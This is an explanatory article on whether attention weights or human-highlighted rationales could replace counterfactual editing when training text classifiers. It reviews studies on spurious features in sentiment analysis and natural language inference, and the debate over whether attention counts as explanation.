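# Attention Weights and Highlighted Rationales as Cheaper Substitutes for Counterfactual Editing in Training Classifiers

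## Why a classifier may need more than labels

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories, such as positive and negative reviews. Developers usually build one by supervised learning. People label thousands of example texts with the right category, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels. The classifier can then sort texts that nobody has labelled.

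The public collection *hcad imdb*, which pairs film reviews with human rewrites of them, includes a review of the film "Second Name" that is labelled negative. The reviewer writes that "Spanish horrors are not bad at all, some are smart with interesting stories", but calls this one "badly directed, badly acted and boring...boring...boring", and "a missed chance for an interesting story". Any reader can see that these criticisms make the review negative, and that the words "Spanish" and "horrors" do not. But the training procedure receives only the text and the word "negative", which doesn't indicate that "boring" is a reason for the label and "smart" and "horrors" are not.

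*Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) describes learning from labels as a credit assignment problem, because many features of a text could be responsible for its label and the algorithm has to determine which ones were. A feature is any property of the input that the classifier can use, often the presence of a particular word. The paper's film-review classifier had 17,744 features, one for each word or punctuation mark that appeared at least four times in 2,000 reviews, but each review's label was only a single yes or no.

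A linear classifier has a weight for every word and adds up the weights of the words in a text. In the simplest version, a total above zero means positive and one below zero means negative. Suppose that in some training set "boring" and "horror" always appear together, and only in negative reviews. Weights of −2 for "boring" and 0 for "horror" contribute −2 to the total for such a review, as do weights of 0 and −2, or −1 and −1. All three pairs fit the labels equally well. A support vector machine (SVM), a common linear classifier, is trained to keep squared weights small, so of these three pairs it would end up with −1 and −1, whose squares add up to 2 rather than 4. Half of the negative weight would then be on "horror", which only names the genre.

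A classifier trained on real reviews can give large weights to words that express no opinion. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained linear classifiers on about 1,700 IMDb film reviews. Among the words with the largest weights, "script", "minutes" and "jesus" counted towards negative, while "will", "my" and "especially" counted towards positive. A follow-up, *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), points out that "horror" had one of the most negative weights and "romance" one of the most positive, although both words name a genre rather than express an opinion. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) gives a similar example from another set of film reviews, where "animated" and "spielberg" counted towards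 positive along with "enjoyable" and "masterpiece".

### Spurious features

The word "horror" does predict the label, so ordinary statistics cannot express why it is the wrong sort of word for a classifier to rely on. In the 2019 paper, Kaushik and colleagues use causality to define an association as spurious when it comes from confounding, such as a common cause, and not from a causal path between the feature and the label. In practice, one can test a feature by changing it and asking whether the label would still be right. The review of "Second Name" would be just as negative if "Spanish horrors" became "Spanish comedies", but not if "boring" became "exciting". A spurious feature therefore predicts the label in the training data but does not make the label correct.

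More labels solve only part of the problem. If "minutes" is associated with negative reviews by coincidence, a larger sample will probably remove the association. But if horror films on IMDb do attract worse reviews, perhaps because genre and production quality are related, the association will remain even with ten times as many reviews.

A list of banned words would not be enough either. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) contrasts "Titanic" with "not". The film's title goes with positive reviews because search engines return positive reviews for famous films, but it has no causal effect on the sentiment. "Not" does affect the sentiment, since even a human reader needs it, but it does not determine the label by itself. The "Second Name" review uses "not" twice, once to praise Spanish horror films ("not bad at all") and once to exclude this film from the praise.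 "Horror" names a genre in that review, but another reviewer in *hcad imdb* uses it to condemn a film: "This movie is an horror!!"

The usual way to find out whether a classifier depends on spurious features is to test it on texts from a different source. In-domain accuracy is the share of correct answers on new texts from the training source, and out-of-domain accuracy is the share on texts from another source. For classifiers trained on IMDb reviews, the 2019 paper measured in-domain accuracy on more IMDb reviews and out-of-domain accuracy on tweets, Yelp reviews and Amazon reviews of products such as beauty products, appliances and gift cards. Film genres don't apply to appliances, whereas "excellent" and "awful" mean much the same everywhere. So a classifier that relies on the word "horror" may do well in-domain, and the word may even raise its accuracy there, but it may do worse on appliance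 reviews.

Out-of-domain accuracy is only an indirect measure, though. As Kaushik and colleagues note in the 2020 follow-up, links between genre and sentiment in book reviews may be useless for reviews of kitchen appliances but still hold for audiobooks. A classifier that ignored genre would gain no accuracy on audiobooks.

### Two tasks and three classifiers

Most of the experiments concern two tasks. The first is sentiment analysis, which here means deciding whether a film review expresses a positive or negative opinion. The second is natural language inference (NLI), in which the classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labeled "neutral"). For example, the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entails "Students are indoors" and contradicts "Students are on the soccer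 field". The standard NLI dataset, SNLI, contains about 570,000 such pairs, all written by people.

Sentiment analysis and NLI make a good contrast because opinions matter more than stated facts in sentiment analysis and less in NLI. Datasets for both tasks contain spurious features. Crowd workers who had to write a contradiction for SNLI often just negated the premise. For example, one premise describes an older man with glasses, and its contradicting hypothesis is "The man has no glasses". As a result, negation words predict "contradiction" more strongly than they should. Earlier researchers, whose work Kaushik and colleagues summarise, found that classifiers could label about 69 percent of SNLI pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone, although the task is to judge how the hypothesis relates to the premise.

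Three kinds of classifier recur:

- An **SVM** is the linear classifier described above, with one weight per word and no notion of word order.
- A **BiLSTM** is a neural network that processes a text word by word in both directions and produces for each word a representation, a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it.
- **BERT** is a larger neural network that its developers first trained on a great deal of general text; researchers then fine-tune it, that is, train it further, on the labelled examples.

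All three are small by the standards of 2026, which makes it practical for a researcher to retrain them many times with one thing changed.

### Explaining a prediction

You can look up an SVM's weights and see that "horror" counts against a film. A neural network has no such list, so researchers compute feature attributions, which are scores meant to measure how much each input word contributed to a prediction. One candidate is the attention weight. Many networks take a weighted average of their word representations before producing an output, and a word's attention weight is its share in that average. Another candidate is saliency, which is computed from the gradient of the output and measures roughly how much the output would change if the word's representation changed slightly.

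*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the model did. If a classifier labels the "Second Name" review negative mainly because of "horrors", an attribution that ranks "boring" highest would look sensible but be wrong about the classifier, while the faithful attribution, with "horrors" on top, would look silly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses this distinction in the era of large language models. It also still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available proxies can give conflicting results.

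To train a better classifier, it is useful to know which words make the label correct. That depends on the review, regardless of what any classifier did with it, so neither property is quite what is needed. If a classifier relies on the wrong words, a perfectly faithful attribution will show those words.

### One review, three treatments

The table shows three ways to get more information from the "Second Name" review than its label gives. The edit is real and comes from *hcad imdb*. The highlights are what a careful annotator would probably mark, and the attention weights are invented for illustration.

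| Treatment | The verdict on the film | "Spanish horrors" | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual editing | becomes "excellently directed, great acting and exciting...exciting...exciting"; the label becomes positive | stays as it was | a person rewrites the review |
| Highlighting | **badly directed**, **badly acted** and **boring...boring...boring**; the label stays negative | stays unmarked | a person marks words while reading |
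| Attention | 0.2 for each "boring", 0.1 for each "badly" | 0.1 for "horrors" | a trained network, with no further human work |

In counterfactual editing, a person rewrites a text just enough to make a different label correct. The editor of this review also changed the "missed chance" to "a great opportunity", and removed the "not" that excluded this film while keeping the one in "not bad at all". The original and the edit then go into the training set together, as counterfactually augmented data (CAD). "Horrors" now occurs once with each label, so it cannot help a classifier tell the two versions apart. The edit shows which words mattered and what would have had to replace them, in the form of an ordinary labelled text that any classifier can train on. The editors were judging what words did in a sentence, not just recognising names of genres. In the review that calls its film "an horror",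 for example, the editor replaced the word with "fabulous".

Highlighting takes less work than counterfactual editing. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators to justify a negative label by marking the words and phrases "that would tell someone not to see the movie". These marked words, called rationales, are one kind of feature feedback, which is information from a person about which parts of an input matter for its label. *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues, 2021) describes feature feedback as extra annotation on the training examples only, and includes boxes drawn on images.

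A rationale marks the evidence for a label but doesn't show what could replace it. It can also be rather coarse. Zaidan and colleagues gave their annotators "the romance was enchanting" as an example highlight, which includes "romance" even though only "enchanting" expresses the opinion. The absence of a highlight is even weaker evidence of which words matter, because the guidelines told annotators that they need not mark everything and could skim a plot summary.

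Attention weights require no extra human work once the network exists. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) gives the example of a BiLSTM applied to a negative film review. The word "waste", from "what a waste of time", stands out in the attention weights, and the network outputs 0.01, close to the most negative score possible. Jain and Wallace point out that people often assume highly weighted words, such as "waste" here, are responsible for the output, and that as far as they knew nobody had formally tested this assumption.

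In the invented example, "horrors" gets a tenth of the attention. That might be an accident of the averaging, or the network might have picked up the same habit as the linear classifiers. Anyone using the weights as a substitute for human judgement would need to know which. The weights would have to reflect the words the network used, and those would have to be the right words, even though the network learned from the same labels that did not settle which words matter. Highlighting avoids this circularity because a person chooses the words. However, Kaushik and colleagues noted in 2019 that although highlights are easier to collect than edits, it is less clear how to train a deep neural network on them.

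In their 2020 follow-up, Kaushik and colleagues ask, "Must humans really intervene", or could automatic attributions such as attention, or cheaper feedback such as highlighting, produce similar results? By results they mean the benefits of editing, which are less reliance on words like "horror" and better accuracy out of domain.

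## Counterfactual editing, the method to be replaced

Whether attention or highlighting can replace counterfactual editing depends on how much the editing achieves. The first results were striking, but later researchers have disputed them.

### How the editors worked

Kaushik and colleagues recruited their editors on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They excluded the longest fifth of the IMDb reviews to keep the editing manageable, and drew 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. They asked two workers to revise each review so that the opposite label fit, keep the text coherent, and change only what was necessary. Without the last instruction, a worker could have turned an attack on a horror film into praise for a romance, leaving the word "horror" associated with negative reviews.

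The researchers inspected every revision over four weeks and rejected about 2 percent because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. Sixty reviews had no acceptable revision. For each of the other 2,440, they kept one revision chosen at random. They used 1,707 of the resulting pairs of original and revised reviews for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing.

Natural language inference needs more edits per example, because each pair has two sentences to change and two other labels to target. Workers rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the other labels while keeping the premise fixed, and in a separate task they rewrote the premise while keeping the hypothesis fixed. Three other workers then judged whether each edited pair deserved its new label, and the researchers settled disagreements. An original pair stayed in the dataset only if all four of its edits were valid. The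 training set had 1,666 original pairs and 6,664 edited ones, about 8,300 in all.

The separate premise edits address the shortcut of ignoring the premise. The hypothesis "The man has no glasses" now appears with three different premises, one for each label, so it no longer reveals the label by itself. A BiLSTM that saw only hypotheses scored 60.2 percent on SNLI after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, but 44.0 percent after training on the same number of pairs from the edited collection. Always predicting the most common label scored 34.7 percent.

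### Edits that no highlight can express

Kaushik and colleagues found eight common kinds of edit in the film reviews. Some swap one piece of evidence for another, such as changing "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10", or a "highly fascinating" film to a "highly expected" one. An annotator asked to highlight the evidence would probably have marked the same words.

Other edits keep the original evidence but change what it means. One reviewer wrote that the world of Atlantis "is fantastic", and the editor changed this to "is supposed to be fantastic", which implies that it falls short. An annotator highlighting the original would mark "fantastic", and a classifier that learned from the highlight to treat the word as positive would get the edited sentence wrong. Another editor made a review sarcastic by putting quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" and adding "(who are they kidding?)".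 Highlighting the original could not convey this sarcasm, because the quotation marks and the added comment were not in it. The same is true of "(or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes)", which an editor inserted into a remark that a film had hardly any action.

Natural language inference provides an even clearer example. The premise "An Indian man standing on the bank of a river" is neutral towards the hypothesis "He is fishing". An editor turned the pair into a contradiction by adding "with only a camera" to the premise. The original pair is neutral because the premise lacks information about whether the man is fishing, and an annotator cannot highlight words that are missing from the text.

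### The original results

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, that Kaushik and colleagues measured on original and on revised film reviews.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BiLSTM, original | BiLSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revisions | 58.3 | 91.2 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
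| Both together | 83.7 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

A BiLSTM trained on original reviews had an accuracy of 79.3 percent on original test reviews but 55.7 percent on revised ones, little better than chance. Training on both kinds raised its accuracy to 81.7 percent on originals (the paper's own table has 81.5) and 92.0 percent on revisions. The extra data alone does not explain this, because training on the same number of unedited reviews gave only 59.6 percent on revisions. BERT lost only about five points on revisions when trained on original reviews alone. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that pretraining on a large body of text protected it, since the spurious patterns may not have held there.

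The scores on revised reviews somewhat overstate how well the method works. The same editors wrote the revised training and test reviews, and their habits were recognisable enough that BERT could tell an original from a revision 77.3 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. A classifier trained on revisions may do well on other revisions partly because it has learned the editors' style.

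The edits also helped on texts from other sources, which make a fairer test. Across five kinds of classifier and three outside sources (Amazon, Yelp and Twitter), training on originals plus revisions beat training on an equal number of texts, all originals, in 14 of 15 comparisons. The BiLSTM's accuracy on Amazon reviews rose from 65.9 to 82.7 percent. But those test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative texts. When Kaushik and colleagues balanced them for their 2020 follow-up, training with the edits still gave higher accuracy in every comparison, though the gains on Amazon were smaller. A BiLSTM with an added attention layer improved from 68.9 to 71.4 percent, and BERT from 80.0 to 83.3. These gains of a few points are a more realistic estimate of the benefit than the earlier gain of seventeen.

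### Why pairing breaks the link between genre and label

Suppose that 100 training reviews contain the word "horror", and 80 of them are negative. The editors revise each review to reverse its label and, as instructed, leave the genre alone. The revised versions therefore include 80 positive and 20 negative reviews containing "horror". Across both sets, the word occurs in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so it no longer predicts the label. In the revisions alone the association is reversed, which helps to explain why classifiers trained only on revisions did so badly on originals.

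The earlier example shows the effect on a linear classifier's weights. A negative review containing "boring" and "horror" had to reach a total of −2, and the SVM split the weight evenly between the two words. When the edited review is added to the training data, its words, "exciting" and "horror", have to reach a total of +2. If "horror" has weight *h*, then "boring" must have weight −2 − *h* and "exciting" must have weight 2 − *h*. The squares of the three weights add up to 8 + 3*h*², which is smallest when *h* is zero, so the SVM puts −2 on "boring", +2 on "exciting" and nothing on "horror".

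Nobody had to identify "horror" as a spurious feature for this to work. The editors only had to leave it alone, and the same goes for "script", "minutes" and any other spurious word. This makes the method convenient, but it also causes its main weakness, because the calculation gives the same result for every word the editors leave alone, including words that do bear on the label.

### More edits or more ordinary examples?

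Kaushik and colleagues tested their inference classifiers only on SNLI and edited versions of it. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) added an out-of-domain test in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a variant of BERT trained on more text, on three training sets: the 8,300 original and edited pairs, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 original pairs without their edits. They then tested each resulting model on MNLI, a dataset for the same task whose premises come from ten sources of text.

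The edited collection did better than the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than 8,300 ordinary pairs. On this evidence, an edit was about as useful as a fresh example. Huang and colleagues suggest that the edits may have helped no more than this because they lacked variety. A minimal edit repeats most of the original sentence, and the edited collection contained about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary pairs. Whether editing is worthwhile then depends on how much an edit costs compared with a new example. *More Bang for Your Buck* (2020), which studied edited yes/no questions about a passage, found notable gains when an edit cost 0.6 times as much as a new question.

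On one set of test pairs, RoBERTa did worse after training on the edited collection, which added thousands of human edits to the 1,700 originals, than after training on the originals alone. Every hypothesis in this set ended with the phrase "and false is not true", which adds a negation but doesn't change the right answer.

### A toy example of incomplete editing

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation for these results. In one example, the premise describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor who wants a contradiction changes "eating" to "drinking", but another could have changed "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, "two" appears equally often with both labels, and a classifier learns to disregard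 numbers just as it learned to disregard "horror".

Their toy example replaces words with numbers. Each text has a label *y*, either +1 or −1, and, in the simplest version, three features. Two are robust, meaning their relation to the label stays the same everywhere, and the third is spurious. Each feature equals *y* times a fixed strength, plus noise with variance 1. The squared strengths of the two robust features add up to 1, and the spurious feature has strength 1, so in the training data it is as informative as the two robust ones combined. Let *a* be the squared strength of the robust feature that editors change. If *a* = 0.2, the edited feature has strength 0.45 and the unedited one 0.89.

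An edit changes the first feature to its typical value under the opposite label and leaves the other two unchanged. Fitting a linear model by least squares, which chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors, then gives the following results.

| Training data | Weight on edited robust feature | Weight on unedited robust feature | Weight on spurious feature | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
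| Originals only | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1/6 |
| Originals and incomplete edits | 0.37 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Originals and edits to both robust features | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The test error is the average squared difference between a model's output and that of the ideal model in the last row, on new data where the spurious feature has become pure noise. Incomplete editing removes the spurious feature, but it also removes the stronger of the two robust features, and the error doubles.

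For other values of *a*, the error after incomplete editing is 1/2 − *a*/(1 + *a*), while the error without editing stays at 1/6. Incomplete editing therefore increases the error when *a* is below 1/2 and reduces it when *a* is above 1/2. Joshi and He put the threshold at about 0.77, but their proof leaves out the correlation between the two robust features, and including it gives 1/2. The correction doesn't change their qualitative conclusion that editing a small part of what matters can be worse than not editing at all.

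Every edit in the toy example changes the same feature, whereas two workers given the same real review often changed different words. One editor may therefore change a feature that another leaves alone, so with real data the feature's weight should shrink rather than fall to zero.

To see how much of the problem remains in practice, Joshi and He sorted the inference edits by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of a single type, or on 1,400 unedited pairs for comparison. After training on edits that only inserted words, RoBERTa scored 79.3 percent on test pairs of that type, compared with 74.9 percent after training on unedited pairs. But it did worse than the comparison model on edits that changed a negation (55.0 versus 69.3 percent) and on edits that swapped single words (67.8 versus 75.2 percent). Training on edits that replaced whole phrases carried over better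 to other types, probably because that category is broad enough to include many of them.

With the total held at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as Joshi and He added more kinds of edit. Collecting more edits was less useful. The edited data beat ordinary data of the same size only up to about 2,000 examples, after which ordinary data did better. A better starting model also reduced the benefit. With the edited data, BERT's accuracy on MNLI rose negligibly, from 59.7 to 60.2 percent, and RoBERTa's fell from 73.8 to 70.0 percent.

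### New spurious features

Editors' habits can also create the kind of pattern that editing was meant to remove. When Kaushik and colleagues' workers turned an entailed hypothesis into a contradicted one, "no" was among the ten words they inserted most often. SNLI already had too many contradictions containing negation words, and Joshi and He found that the edits increased the proportion. They tested RoBERTa on MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise. Its accuracy was 63.3 percent after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7 percent after training on the edited ones. This fits Huang and colleagues' result with "and false is not true".

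A similar problem appears outside these two tasks. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, trained detectors of sexism and hate speech on edited texts. These detectors were more likely than ones trained on unedited data to flag harmless texts that mentioned a gender or an identity group. A more varied set of edits reduced the problem, which agrees with Joshi and He's diagnosis.

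### Replies and re-tests

Two later groups accepted the diagnosis but changed the training instead of the edits. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, call the neglect of unedited features "myopia". They added two training penalties, one of which favours features that work in both the original and the edited data. With the human edits, BERT's average out-of-domain accuracy rose from 89.0 to 90.1 percent on sentiment and from 63.5 to 64.7 percent on inference.

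*PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent texts with the same label similarly and texts with different labels differently. An edited review differs from its original only in the edited words but from other reviews in many ways, so comparing it with all of them pushes the network to use more than the edited words. The paper also re-tests the 2019 datasets by comparing the human edits with equal amounts of unedited data. The table shows average out-of-domain accuracy in percent.

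| Task and model | Unedited data, ordinary training | Human edits, ordinary training | Unedited data, best contrastive method | Human edits, PairCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | 85.4 | 86.3 | 86.4 | 87.7 |
| Sentiment, RoBERTa | 87.1 | 87.7 | 89.5 | 89.9 |
| Inference, BERT | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.4 | 55.6 |
| Inference, RoBERTa | 64.7 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 66.8 |

With ordinary training, the edits added less than a point on sentiment. On inference, they made almost no difference to BERT and slightly hurt RoBERTa. PairCFR gave the best result in every row, but most of RoBERTa's improvement came from contrastive learning, which also worked without edits. Adding the edits to contrastive learning improved RoBERTa by less than one point. They helped BERT more, adding about three points on inference.

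Editing seems to work better for sentiment than for inference, perhaps because the editor has to change more of the text. Reversing a film review means finding nearly every expression of opinion in it, as the editor of the "Second Name" review did, whereas changing one word can reverse an inference pair. If so, sentiment edits cover more of the robust features and fall on the safer side of Joshi and He's threshold. Another experiment by Qiu and colleagues suggests that more varied edits help with inference too. When they trained T5, another pretrained language model, with up to four edits per original pair instead of one, out-of-domain accuracy rose from 58.6 to 64.5 percent. The training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 pairs, which may explain part of the gain, but 20,000 unedited pairs gave only 61.2 percent.

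All these models are small and dated, and Qiu and colleagues left larger ones for future work. As recently as October 2026, *COFFEQA*, a paper on training language models to answer questions, observed that fine-tuning large language models on counterfactual data had received limited attention. The benefit of human edits for a current model is therefore still uncertain, though the step from BERT to RoBERTa gives no reason to expect a large benefit. The 2019 edits are now also used as test material, as Huang and colleagues had recommended. For instance, *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) translates the inference edits into other languages to test classifiers on them.

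### What a substitute has to supply

Attention weights and highlights can at best identify the words that a label depends on, whereas an edit also supplies a new text with a different label. If an annotator highlights "boring" and leaves "horror" unmarked, "horror" still occurs mostly in negative reviews, and a classifier trained in the ordinary way will learn to use it. The new text evened out the counts of "horror" across positive and negative reviews, and it is also the classifier's only possible source for the phrase "supposed to be fantastic".

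A substitute that only picks out words therefore has to pick the right ones, and its training method has to make up for the missing text. If that method taught the classifier to ignore everything unmarked, the substitute would also have the problem of incomplete editing, since annotators do not mark every word that matters. But the substitute has less to match than the first results suggested. Counterfactual editing adds a few points of out-of-domain accuracy on sentiment, and on inference it adds hardly anything beyond what the same number of ordinary examples would give.

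## Do attention weights show what a model used?

People usually expect attention weights to pick out the right words because the weights seem to show which words the network used. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022) call each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is" in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*. Researchers have been testing this idea since 2019 and still disagree about how much of it is true.

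### Computing attention and saliency

A BiLSTM produces a representation **h**ₜ for each word of a text. An attention layer scores every representation, converts the scores into weights, and adds up the representations in proportion to those weights. For a film review, the steps are:

- Score: *s*ₜ = **v** · tanh(**W** **h**ₜ + **b**)
- Attention weight (the "softmax"): *α*ₜ = exp(*s*ₜ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)
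- Weighted sum: **c** = Σₜ *α*ₜ **h**ₜ
- Output: *ŷ* = σ(**θ** · **c**)

The network learns **v**, **W**, **b** and **θ** during training. The function σ maps any total to a value between 0 (negative) and 1 (positive). In natural language inference, the score also depends on a representation of the hypothesis, so the weights on the premise change with the hypothesis.

Saliency starts from the output and works backwards. Each word has an embedding **e**ₜ, the list of numbers that the network looks up before it considers any context. The saliency measure that Jain and Wallace used amounts to

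*g*ₜ = | **e**ₜ · ∂*ŷ*/∂**e**ₜ |

where ∂*ŷ*/∂**e**ₜ is the gradient of the output with respect to the embedding. They held the attention weights fixed while computing it. They also used a more direct measure, called leave-one-out: delete a word, run the network again, and record how much the output changes.

This example uses the three-word review "boring horror film" and invented numbers. It leaves out the network's BiLSTM to keep the arithmetic short, so each word's representation is its embedding.

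| | boring | horror | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score *s* | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention weight *α* | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| **θ** · **h** | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| Contribution to the total, *α* × (**θ** · **h**) | −0.67 | −0.98 | 0 |
| Saliency *g* | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Change in output when the word is deleted | −0.11 | +0.13 | −0.02 |

The contributions add up to −1.64, and the output is 0.16, a fairly confident "negative". Attention ranks "boring" first, but "horror" contributes more to the total, and both saliency and leave-one-out rank "horror" first. Oddly, deleting "boring" in the leave-one-out test makes the output more negative, because most of its attention then shifts to "horror".

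Some versions of saliency use only the size of the gradient, without multiplying by the embedding. In this small network, they would rank the words exactly as attention does. How well attention appears to show what the model used therefore depends partly on the measure it is compared with.

### Why a large weight need not mean a large effect

In the example, "horror" gets little more than a third of the attention that "boring" gets, but its representation counts four times as heavily towards "negative", so it contributes more to that label overall. This can happen simply because the numbers in one representation are larger than those in the other. An attention weight multiplies a representation but doesn't measure its size.

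The other problem arises before the attention layer. A BiLSTM has already passed information along the sentence in both directions, so the representation at "film" may contain much of the information from "boring" and "horror". Suppose the three words are so thoroughly mixed that **θ** · **h** is −1.64 at every position. Any three weights that add up to one will then give an output of 0.16. A heatmap might show nearly all the attention on "film", and a reader would wrongly conclude that the network had based its output on that word.

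How much either problem matters depends on what people mean when they call attention an explanation. They may mean that the weights are faithful, so that the highly weighted words drove the output. A stronger claim is that the explanation is unique, so that no very different set of weights would have produced the same output. A weaker claim is that attention gives a useful ranking, in which higher-ranked words tend to matter more. Some people mean only that the weights are plausible to a human reader. Most of the experiments provide evidence about only one or two of these claims.

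### Comparing attention with other measures

Jain and Wallace trained BiLSTMs with attention on a range of datasets and compared attention with saliency and leave-one-out, using a rank correlation called Kendall's τ. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs in a text that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the three-word example, attention and saliency agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so τ is 0.33. The table gives average correlations for four of the datasets. Where it gives two figures, they are the lowest and highest averages across labels.

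| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention and saliency | BiLSTM: attention and leave-one-out | No mixing of words: attention and saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| SST, single sentences from film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Newsgroup posts on hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

On IMDb reviews, attention and saliency order roughly two thirds of word pairs the same way, compared with half by chance. The last column gives the results after Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple layer that processes each word separately. The correlation rose on every dataset, which suggests that the BiLSTM's mixing of information across words causes much of the disagreement.

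A long review contains many irrelevant words whose order is mostly noise, which could lower τ even if the rankings agreed about the few important words. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but reply that noise should also have lowered the correlation between saliency and leave-one-out. On average, those two measures agreed with each other considerably more than either did with attention, except on SNLI. Jain and Wallace concede that attention might still agree with the other measures about the top few words, which are the ones that matter when choosing words for training.

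A more basic objection to this kind of test is that when attention and saliency disagree, saliency may be at fault. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, recounts an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues gave image classifiers random parameters, or trained them on random labels, and then computed several kinds of saliency map. Only two of the methods fully passed, while the others produced maps that looked much the same whether or not the classifier had learned anything. Chaszczewicz also cites later work by Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation among various attribution methods and argued that agreement is a poor test because it requires assuming that one of the methods is already nearly right.

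### Deleting the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, avoided part of this problem by intervening in the network. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted category changed. Their classifiers sorted questions into ten topics and predicted the star ratings of film, Yelp and Amazon reviews.

Zeroing the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than zeroing a random one. Where it did not, the two weights were usually similar in size. So attention contains some information about importance, but the effects were often tiny. In one type of network, which attended to whole sentences, about 8 to 12 percent of texts had a decision that changed when the highest weight was zeroed but not when a random one was. In 84 to 90 percent of texts, neither change affected the decision, although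 most of these texts had ten sentences or fewer. Redundancy explains some of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

To allow for redundancy, Serrano and Smith deleted attention weights cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked, and counted how many deletions it took to flip the decision. A good ranking should require few. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random order, with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and with ranking by that gradient multiplied by the weight. In the three-word example, both gradient-based rankings would put "horror" first.

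Deleting attention weights in order of size usually took fewer deletions to change a network's decision than deleting them in random order, but ordering them by gradient did better. In ten of the 16 networks that mixed words or sentences before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer deletions than the attention order for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, texts where the gradient order needed fewer deletions outnumbered texts where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to one. When the network attended to individual words after a recurrent layer like a BiLSTM, the decision often held until a large fraction of several hundred weights had been deleted, so an explanation would include too many words to be useful, whichever order was used.

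Decisions flipped much sooner when each representation mixed in only two neighbours on either side, and sooner still without mixing. Without mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. These results fit Jain and Wallace's correlations, though the two papers used different tests. In a BiLSTM, deleting the representation at "boring" does not remove the word's influence, because neighbouring representations also contain information about it.

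### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also tested whether a prediction depends on its particular attention weights. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times, without changing the representations, and recorded the median change in output. For the review containing "what a waste of time", the median change was 0.006. Across the datasets, they found many texts where one word had a very large weight and shuffling still made almost no difference to the output.

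Jain and Wallace then searched for "adversarial" weights, as different as possible from the originals, that changed the output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical weights and 0.69 for weights with no overlap. The search often found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. In the "waste of time" review, it found weights that fell mainly on the word "was" and still gave an output of 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be the word responsible for that output. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records. For patients with diabetes, moving the attention did change the output, probably because a few words carried most of the evidence.

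Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected this argument. No trained network had produced the adversarial weights, because Jain and Wallace had detached the attention layer from the rest of the network and chosen new weights separately for each review. An average IMDb review in their data has 179 words, and the network reduces these to a single number, so we would expect many weightings to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that an explanation can be correct without being the only one. If a reviewer calls a film boring and badly acted, either criticism would support a negative label.

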